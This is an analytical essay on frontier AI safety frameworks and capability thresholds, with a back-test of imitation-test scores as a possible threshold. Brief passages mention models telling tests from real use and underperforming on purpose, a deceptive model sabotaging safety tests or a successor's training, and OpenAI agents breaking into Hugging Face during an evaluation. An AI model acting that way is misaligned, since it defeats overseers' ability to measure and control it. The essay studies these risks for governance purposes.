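Developers wrote safety frameworks to catch dangerous abilities before they release a model, and sometimes before they finish building it, whereas disclosure rules and lawsuits deal with systems that people already use. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, according to *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025). Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

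*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had a safety framework by the end of 2025. Governments have begun to rely on these documents. California makes large developers publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which also calls for a framework.

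Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by particular things a model could do or help someone do, such as making a biological weapon. None of them uses an imitation test as a threshold, and the EU Code doesn't call for one.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer begins with a threat model, an account of who could cause what harm with a capability, and by what steps. In one of OpenAI's, someone with basic technical training but no specialist skill gets enough help from a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it with thresholds:

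1. There is a plausible path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
3. The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to stop or repair it.

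The developer then sets the threshold. OpenAI sets two. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold much like "High", for models that can significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

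Nobody can test such a threshold directly, since that would mean letting amateurs try to make a weapon. Developers use substitute tests, such as questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, states that some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. To determine that, OpenAI also consults experts and has people try to get harmful help from the model.

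The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. For example, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the imitation test. OpenAI treats the performance it elicits in one round of tests as a lower bound on what users might later get from the model. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public policy log (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

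According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI's approach is to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

This much uncertainty calls for a margin for error. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because the company could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests had not ruled out meaningful help for novices. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below the threshold, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025. A numerical margin has proved harder to set. Anthropic's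 first policy called for a margin large enough for a model to grow sixfold in scale after a test without crossing a threshold, but the company later conceded that it could not predict this with confidence using its methods.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who run the business that sells a model then decide whether it is too dangerous. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they justify going ahead mainly on the grounds that other developers' models are just as risky, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

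The last step is to apply safeguards. OpenAI requires a "High" model to have protection against misuse before release, and security against theft. It promised to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include programs that screen conversations, as well as rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

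GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, so outsiders can now infer less from a threshold about what Anthropic will do when it reaches one.

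OpenAI has moved some of its checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes isolating models' computing environments during research, testing the models' behaviour and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse on release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

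### Where posing as a person comes in

The ability to pass for human can matter as one step in a threat model. An attacker breaking into a company's network may need an employee's password, and a program that writes convincingly as a colleague could get the employee to reveal it. OpenAI includes such deception under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". But OpenAI treats this as a research category, which it studies without setting a threshold.

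Anthropic has four capability thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers persuasion, though the company wants evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users, mainly because a deceptive model could sabotage its own safety tests or the training of its successor. Passing for human would be of little use in such sabotage, because the model would have to deceive Anthropic's own staff, who know it is an AI.

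### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework came closer than either of these to the abilities that imitation tests involve. It tracked four risks, one of which was persuasion, and rated models on this scale:

| Level | How persuasive the model's writing or conversation is |
|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as very poor human writing |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human material, such as an average news article |
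| High | Comparable to a world-class persuader who can change opinion across a country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |

OpenAI could release only models that rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The ratings did not depend on whether readers mistook a model's writing for a person's.

Some of the early tests compared models' persuasiveness with people's. In 2024 OpenAI compared political messages by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put it just inside Medium. For later models, OpenAI took posts from r/changemyview, the forum where the Zurich team ran its covert experiment, and had human raters compare the models' replies with members' replies in private. The models ranked around the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies.

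When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the tests in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) pitted one language model against another:

- In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 played a con artist asking for money from GPT-4o, which had $100. It got a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than OpenAI's other models. It tended to ask for only two or three dollars, so it collected less in total than some of them.
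- In MakeMeSay, it had to steer GPT-4o into saying a secret word without GPT-4o catching on. It succeeded 72% of the time, again the best result.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion. The rating may well have been right, but the model's scores on two persuasion tests are poor evidence for it. The scale compares a model with human persuaders, but the target in both tests was a chatbot, and a chatbot that gives away imaginary money isn't much like a voter or a pensioner with savings. A few weeks after the rating, Jones and Bergen reported that the same model had convinced most of their interrogators that it was human.

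In mid-April 2025, about two weeks after the imitation-test preprint, OpenAI published a new version of its framework that no longer covered persuasion. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through the written rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. None of this referred to imitation tests, and the timing looks like coincidence.

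Persuasion fits poorly with the five conditions in the new framework. Propaganda and fraud existed before 2021, their harm usually builds up gradually, and a laboratory test is weak evidence of what a campaign could do to a country. Monitoring lets OpenAI see a network of accounts producing thousands of similar messages, which no test before release would reveal. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and OpenAI gave up the one rating that could have stopped it from releasing a model for being too persuasive.

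OpenAI returned to the subject because of the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework sets out tiers of increasing capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and again thinks that monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing beforehand.

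### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of conversations, with severe harm as a likely result.

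The company tests this by having participants discuss a subject, such as a financial decision, with the model. Researchers then compare the change in their beliefs and actions with the change among people who only read prepared information. That November, the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. This design suits the threat better than MakeMePay does because it measures effects on people. However, changing a volunteer's mind is still far from causing severe harm across a society, and the threshold does not define "substantially" with a number.

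The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess. The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It particularly mentions multi-turn conversations and cases where people are unaware of the influence or couldn't reasonably detect it. This includes both a bot posing as a person and a chatbot that admits to being an AI but hides what it is trying to sell.

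Under the Code, developers should set measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's document is its public summary for the Code, so the lack of tiers for manipulation looks like a gap that regulators could question.

### A threshold that a model may have met

A model with tools meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

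In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level. It paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. New monitoring systems were supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they monitored.

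By mid-August, some Astra training had resumed in the more secure environments. OpenAI had promised in its framework a halt until it specified safeguards for the "Critical" level, so whether it kept that promise depends on whether the new controls count as those safeguards. OpenAI was already planning to revise the framework.

OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence from its own evaluations of Astra, before it had established that the model was over the threshold. Because Astra already existed, an outside evaluator with access to it could check the result with similar tests.

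### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns how fast AI improves. A company whose models do much of its research might advance faster than anyone could check the results. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase.

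Progress of this kind compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That threshold is easier to reach, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

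OpenAI tracks the same danger with a very different threshold:

| | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | Twice the normal rate | Five times the 2024 rate |
| Evidence | Observed or expected | Sustained for several months |
| Alternative route | Models that could replace all its researchers | A superhuman AI researcher |
| Planned response | Security projects, monitoring of all AI development, published risk reports | Halt development until safeguards are specified |

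Anthropic has had trouble establishing whether it has crossed such a threshold. Its previous policy, still in effect in early February 2026, had a different threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic said at the time that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. That May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse questions. In August, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up was less than double.

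METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. The interval is too wide to tell from the measurements alone whether progress had doubled. They suggest a rate well below OpenAI's fivefold mark, though the two companies use different baselines.

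METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, took the evidence to show that Anthropic had crossed it.

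On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

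A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark score shows faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for proof will put its safeguards in place late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had not noticed a significant acceleration until afterwards.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the decision. The filing doesn't name the future models, or give the speed-up that Anthropic expects or a date for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing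 the causes of the speed-up could show rivals how to go faster. His reason is a serious one, but withholding the evidence means that the public has to trust the company on the threshold where its forecasts matter most.

Anthropic doesn't have to stop when a model crosses the threshold, but if it publishes a risk report on such models with significant redactions, it must let at least one outside reviewer see a nearly complete version.

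### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. They also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

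| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Thresholds fall mainly under analysis and evaluation, the weakest area. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. "Meaningful" help for novices and "substantially" changed beliefs also lack a stated measure. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet on any list.

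The scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They also measure a young field by the standards of industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%. The ceiling of 54% is more useful because it counts only practices that at least one AI company has already adopted.

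Bengio and colleagues give no scores, but they observe that most of these commitments remain voluntary and that evidence about AI's risks emerges more slowly than its abilities do. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts and find no agreement on how to estimate the risk that a threshold is meant to limit. The EU Code calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for this but doesn't define them. The three assessments are less independent than their separate publication suggests, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on all of them.

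Each company still sets its own thresholds, such as the twofold and fivefold marks for automated research. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common ones, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would agree on shared measures of progress and would have to show they could reliably monitor their models before building more powerful ones. One measure would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, on geometric average, has a perplexity of 10.

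Perplexity is more closely related to imitation than anything in the current frameworks, because people wrote much of the text that models learn to predict. But it involves no judge, and a model can predict human writing very well while stating in every conversation that it is an AI. OpenAI argued for common thresholds partly for commercial reasons. It had paused work on its strongest models in September and wanted rules that would let a developer pause without falling behind rivals.

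## How much should the record of imitation tests count in choosing thresholds?

No developer has used an imitation test as a capability threshold, but we can apply such a threshold to past scores and see which systems would have crossed it. Investors test trading rules on old prices in the same way, and call it a back-test.

One rule worth trying is that a system crosses the threshold if judges take it for human at least 30% of the time, roughly the mark the University of Reading used in 2014. Another is that it needs a win rate of at least 50% in a three-party test.

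### The back-test

| System and test | Judged human | At least 30%? | At least 50%, three-party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random PARRY, transcripts only, 1973 | 51% | Yes | Only if reading counts |
| PC Therapist, one topic, 1991 | 50% | Yes | Not tested |
| Cleverbot, four minutes, 2011 | 59% | Yes | Not tested |
| Eugene Goostman, five minutes, 2014 | 33% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o with persona prompt, two-party | 77% | Yes | Not tested |
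| GPT-4o without, three-party | 21% | No | No |
| ELIZA, three-party | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona prompt, three-party | 36% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt, three-party | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona prompt, three-party | 38% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt, three-party | 56% | Yes | Yes |

The scores for ELIZA and the language models come from Jones and Bergen, who took the 77% from an earlier study. The table shows how much the result under each rule depends on the design of the test. It can't be used to rank the systems, because the judges, formats and time limits differ, so Cleverbot's 59% doesn't make it more convincing than GPT-4.5 at 36%.

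The 30% rule would have triggered safeguards in 1991 for a program that passed off nonsense as whimsy, and again in 2014 for Goostman, which had scored 29% two years earlier. GPT-4o scores above or below 30% depending on how it is tested, so a developer could have avoided the safeguards by choosing the three-party test and leaving out the persona prompt.

The 50% rule does better, provided that judges have to ask questions. Only language models with a persona prompt then cross the threshold. Without that condition, the version of PARRY that printed its sentences at random would have crossed it. The result still depends on whom the researchers recruit, since LLaMa with its persona prompt crosses the threshold with online workers but not with students.

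Whether a model passes also depends on what counts as reaching 50%. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below chance. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed with online workers even without the persona prompt, at 42% and 47%, though both clearly failed with students. The standard is easier to meet in a small study. In 30 games, 10 wins is just significantly below half (one-sided p = 0.049), but 11 wins is not (p = 0.10). Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges, and in a forced-choice test of that size, fooling one more would have been enough to pass.

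That standard is too generous to support a claim that a machine matches a person, but for a safety threshold it errs toward caution, as it should. A developer could avoid the safeguards only by running a study large enough to show that people can still tell the difference, so after a small or careless study the safeguards would still apply. OpenAI already reasons this way when it treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

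A threshold also needs a margin for error, but an imitation test leaves hardly any room for one. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without any new training. To allow for another doubling, a developer would have to set an alert at 25%. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 23% overall and 27% with online workers, and the higher score would have triggered that alert.

### What each crossing would have justified

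PC Therapist and Cleverbot probably needed no safeguards. Goostman might have justified a label identifying it as a program.

GPT-4.5 is a more serious case. OpenAI could have addressed impersonation by restricting prompts that tell the model to deny being an AI, looking for accounts that run many invented characters, and warning banks and dating sites. A pass would not have justified halting training or strengthening protection against theft of the model, because it is not evidence of the dangers those measures address. Withholding GPT-4.5 alone would also have achieved little, because LLaMa met the same threshold with the same prompt, and Meta had let anyone download it since 2024.

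One can also check the test against criteria that someone wrote for choosing thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the word "tripwire" for a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly protection, and sets five criteria:

| Criterion for a tripwire | Passing for human in a short chat |
|---|---|
| It has a plausible threat model | Partly, through fraud and covert influence |
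| The protection is hard to put in place | Partly. Labels are cheap, but reliably stopping users from assigning a false identity is hard |
| The damage could be very high without it | Nobody has shown this |
| The definition can guide the design of demanding tests | Yes, though existing tests are short and have low stakes |
| The capability might emerge fairly soon | It already has |

The damage criterion is the main obstacle. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. Americans reported $6.57 billion in losses from investment fraud to the FBI in 2024, including fraud that didn't involve AI. Karnofsky also uses fraud as an example of a harm that may not meet the criterion, because early cases would lead banks to invest in better detection before losses grew too large.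 That expectation is reasonable but not certain, since reported losses from investment fraud nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, when banks already had strong reasons to improve detection.

The record of imitation tests gives little reason to use passing for human as a threshold for severe risk. It might justify a lower tier of protection, such as monitoring and account bans.

### Lessons for other thresholds

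The back-test is more useful as a guide to designing thresholds, because its main problems would also affect tests for hacking or biological weapons.

PC Therapist and Goostman did well largely because their authors chose a role that excused bad answers. A developer is less likely to mistake such a trick for danger if it starts from the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend three steps:

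1. Decide how much risk is too much. For example, a limit might say how far the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage may rise.
2. Map the paths that lead from a model's abilities to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that the capability threshold.

Anyone who had tried this with the chatbots of 1991 would have got stuck at the second step, because they would have found no path from whimsical conversation to serious damage. Koessler and her co-authors also criticise developers for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that harm is. This can make thresholds too strict, since criminals may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

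A weak control helps catch tricks that the threat model doesn't cover. ELIZA's low score showed that Jones and Bergen's interrogators could spot a bad machine, while random PARRY exposed a test that failed to detect one. Biological tests need a weak control too. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which people without expertise try to make a weapon, some with the model and some with only search engines and textbooks. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers would substitute safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, such as work with a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. The group without the model would show what people can do anyway. A third group, with an old, weak model, would be the weak control. If this group did as well as the group with the new model, the tasks would probably be too easy to reveal the difference between the models.

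People still can't agree on when a machine first passed Turing's test, because each organiser chose the prompt, the judges and the pass mark. Fixing these in advance would settle the date, but a safety test shouldn't rely on a single fixed prompt, because criminals will keep looking for better ones. It would make more sense to fix the effort, for example by requiring a certain number of specialists to spend a certain number of hours improving the prompts, then testing the best one on new participants. Jones and Bergen's exploratory study was a small version of this.

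The last problem is that nobody had decided what to do if a model passed. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) discusses the alternative, in which a developer names a capability and the protection that capability will require before any model has it. Koessler and colleagues give the main reason for deciding early, which is that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. OpenAI's remark that the test "went whooshing by" is a judgment in hindsight. It may be right, but OpenAI had never said what it would do if passing turned out to matter.

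Today's frameworks only partly fix this. Stelling and colleagues want each measured level of risk to have a matching level of protection that must be in place once a model reaches it. They found that companies tend to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them. Fixed limits also give companies a reason to produce risk estimates just below them, so someone outside the company should be able to check the estimates.

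### What a quiet pass can't predict

The lessons about design are much stronger than the argument that the imitation test sets a precedent. According to that argument, daily life went on after machines crossed a famous line, so people may worry too much about the next one.

The argument from this record relies on a single milestone that nobody had tied to a harm. Even if ten milestones had passed without trouble, and we could treat them as independent draws from the same pool, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of milestones that cause trouble would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. With only one milestone, the limit is 95%. There is also no good reason to treat a five-minute chat and help with a biological weapon as draws from the same pool.

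Fraud usually involves many victims, so the losses show up in statistics and banks and police have a chance to respond, whereas a single successful attack with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Karnofsky cites estimates that COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output, and notes that few people now have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. A model that supplied the expertise would remove one of those barriers, perhaps with no visible effect for years. Even if it created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be about a 95% chance of five years without one.

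Karnofsky (2025) writes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that governments face a problem because many risks have not emerged yet but could do so quickly. A threshold has to work before there is a record of harm, so the lack of such a record can't count for much in choosing the threshold.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows how hard it is to interpret a quiet period. By the time Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Fox adds in *5 Takes on Mythos* that one flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic did not release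 the model to the public, but let about 50 organisations use it to repair their software.

A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that fears of a surge in hacking looked overstated and that some people in cybersecurity thought the response had been overblown. By then, officials in several countries had met banks to assess the danger, and the White House was considering rules on releasing new models.

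The month may have been quiet because Mythos was less dangerous than Anthropic thought, or because the restrictions worked. Fox leans towards the second explanation. The calm after GPT-4.5's pass is easier to interpret, because OpenAI was already selling the model to anyone and did not restrict it in response. That calm is fairly good evidence that this ability, at this level, did not cause a sudden disaster, but it is not evidence about Mythos. Fox also notes that "there's no evidence of real-world impact" sounds defensible until a model crosses a dangerous threshold. In July, only three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

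### Do capability milestones change the world suddenly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best general argument for expecting little from a milestone. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they compare artificial general intelligence with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion nobody could miss and which soon affected the war. They don't expect general AI to arrive as obviously or have effects as quickly, because no clear test marks its arrival and its economic effects depend on firms building useful products, retraining workers and reorganising, which took decades for electricity. They mention Turing's test as the best-known attempt to use behaviour as a sign of humanlike thought, and say that such attempts always end with a machine that passes without thinking like a human.

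They also separate capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit an AI's power by controlling what it may do, however capable it is. The imitation test fits this account well because GPT-4.5 could pass for human, but in ChatGPT it had no instructions to do so and no way to approach strangers.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but the article cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking an institution. It also cites a survey in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. These figures measure whether people have used AI at all, so they don't refute the claim that deep changes to an economy are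 slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum reply from 2026, grants much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's effects.

The least cautious users matter most for safety thresholds, because most thresholds are about misuse. A criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval or a training programme for its staff, so the argument from slow adoption is much weaker for misuse than for productivity and jobs, where it is strong. Attackers face other obstacles, and defenders can add more. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used it to repair them, so a developer should revisit its thresholds as defences improve or weaken.

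The two camps are closer on automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will lead to an unlimited speed-up, but they want early warning systems for it because they could be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still makes an exception for a break of this kind, but maintains that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters expect continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around when AI automates AI research. People who agree on little else therefore support a threshold for automated research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have one.

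### Thresholds set by outcomes

If test scores are poor guides to impact, a framework could try to measure impact directly. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a well-known way to do this in 2023. His "modern Turing test" gives an AI $100,000 and asks it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to research products, deal with suppliers and sell to real customers, but it would not have to seem human.

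This test is harder to pass with a clever persona, but it has some of the old problems, including luck. If 2% of ordinary attempts succeeded by chance, someone who ran 50 copies of a weak system would see at least one success about 64% of the time. The organisers would have to fix the number of attempts and compare the AI with people who started with the same amount of money. They would also need a threat model, since making money is not a harm. The most plausible one concerns AI systems that could gather resources without a human in charge, an ability Karnofsky includes among those worth watching.

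The more serious drawback is delay. A test that takes several months may end after the developer has replaced the model, and waiting for effects on society takes even longer. AI as Normal Technology points out that people can apply definitions of general AI based on economic impact only in retrospect. On a smaller scale, Anthropic was late to recognize that its research had sped up.

Other industries avoid the delay by estimating outcomes before they happen. According to Koessler and colleagues, US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers calculate the risk from how parts can fail instead of waiting a billion hours to observe it.

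AI developers can't yet estimate risk reliably. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods assume one can list the ways a system might fail, but a language model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. Near misses and small harms can also show that a threshold is too high, so a framework could require a review when they occur. But they shouldn't be the only trigger for protection against irreversible harm.

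### When an imitation test is the right instrument

Some harms depend on someone believing that a machine is human. Romance fraud is the clearest example, and a network of fake citizens on a forum is another. For these harms, an imitation test measures a step in the threat model, but the five-minute version measures it badly.

| | Jones and Bergen's short test | A test for romance and investment fraud |
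|---|---|---|
| Target population | Students and online workers | People like the usual victims, including older adults and users of dating apps |
| Warning | They know that one witness is a machine | They agree beforehand to some deception, but don't know when or by whom |
| Length | Five minutes | Several weeks |
| Stakes | None for a wrong answer | Money that participants may keep or send |
| Control | ELIZA and a human witness | Trained human operators, a weak program, and the same model with an honest label |
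| Outcome | Which witness seems human | Whether people send money, how much, and what the operation cost |

Jones and Bergen suggest some of these changes, partly because longer tests would give a better estimate of how well models could sustain a deception. The week-long texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues comes closest to the right-hand column, but its request was harmless.

It is important to include a group that is told the chatbot is artificial. If people in this group send as much money as those who aren't told, the chatbot's ability to pass for human isn't the problem, and a disclosure rule won't help them. If they send much less, the difference between the two groups measures the harm done by concealment.

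The outcome measure should include cost because a program can be less convincing than a person and still do more damage. Suppose that a human team holds 100 conversations a month and 5 people pay. For the same money, a model might hold 10,000 conversations and persuade 1 person in 200. It would be a tenth as successful per conversation, but there would be 50 victims instead of 5. Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion also depends on whether AI dramatically increases the effect per dollar. He suggests testing this by randomly assigning volunteers to traditional or AI-based persuasion and comparing how many change their minds or their votes.

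Such a trial would be expensive. Researchers would need about 680 participants in each group, or more than 2,700 for the four groups in the table, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of people who pay, at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would also need careful ethical review, and participants would need to be able to leave at any time and receive a full explanation at the end.

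Developers would naturally want to run a cheaper test first, as Karnofsky recommends in general. He calls the hardest practical test of a capability a "limit eval", and suggests designing cheaper tests so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. The ordinary imitation test doesn't meet this condition for fraud, because its interrogators know that one witness is a machine, while fraud victims usually have no such warning. MGonz, for example, held the attention of an unsuspecting student but would have done badly with a prepared judge. So failing an imitation test doesn't show that a model is safe in this respect. A better screening test would use short chats with people who aren't looking for a machine, and ask them only afterwards whom they thought they were talking to.
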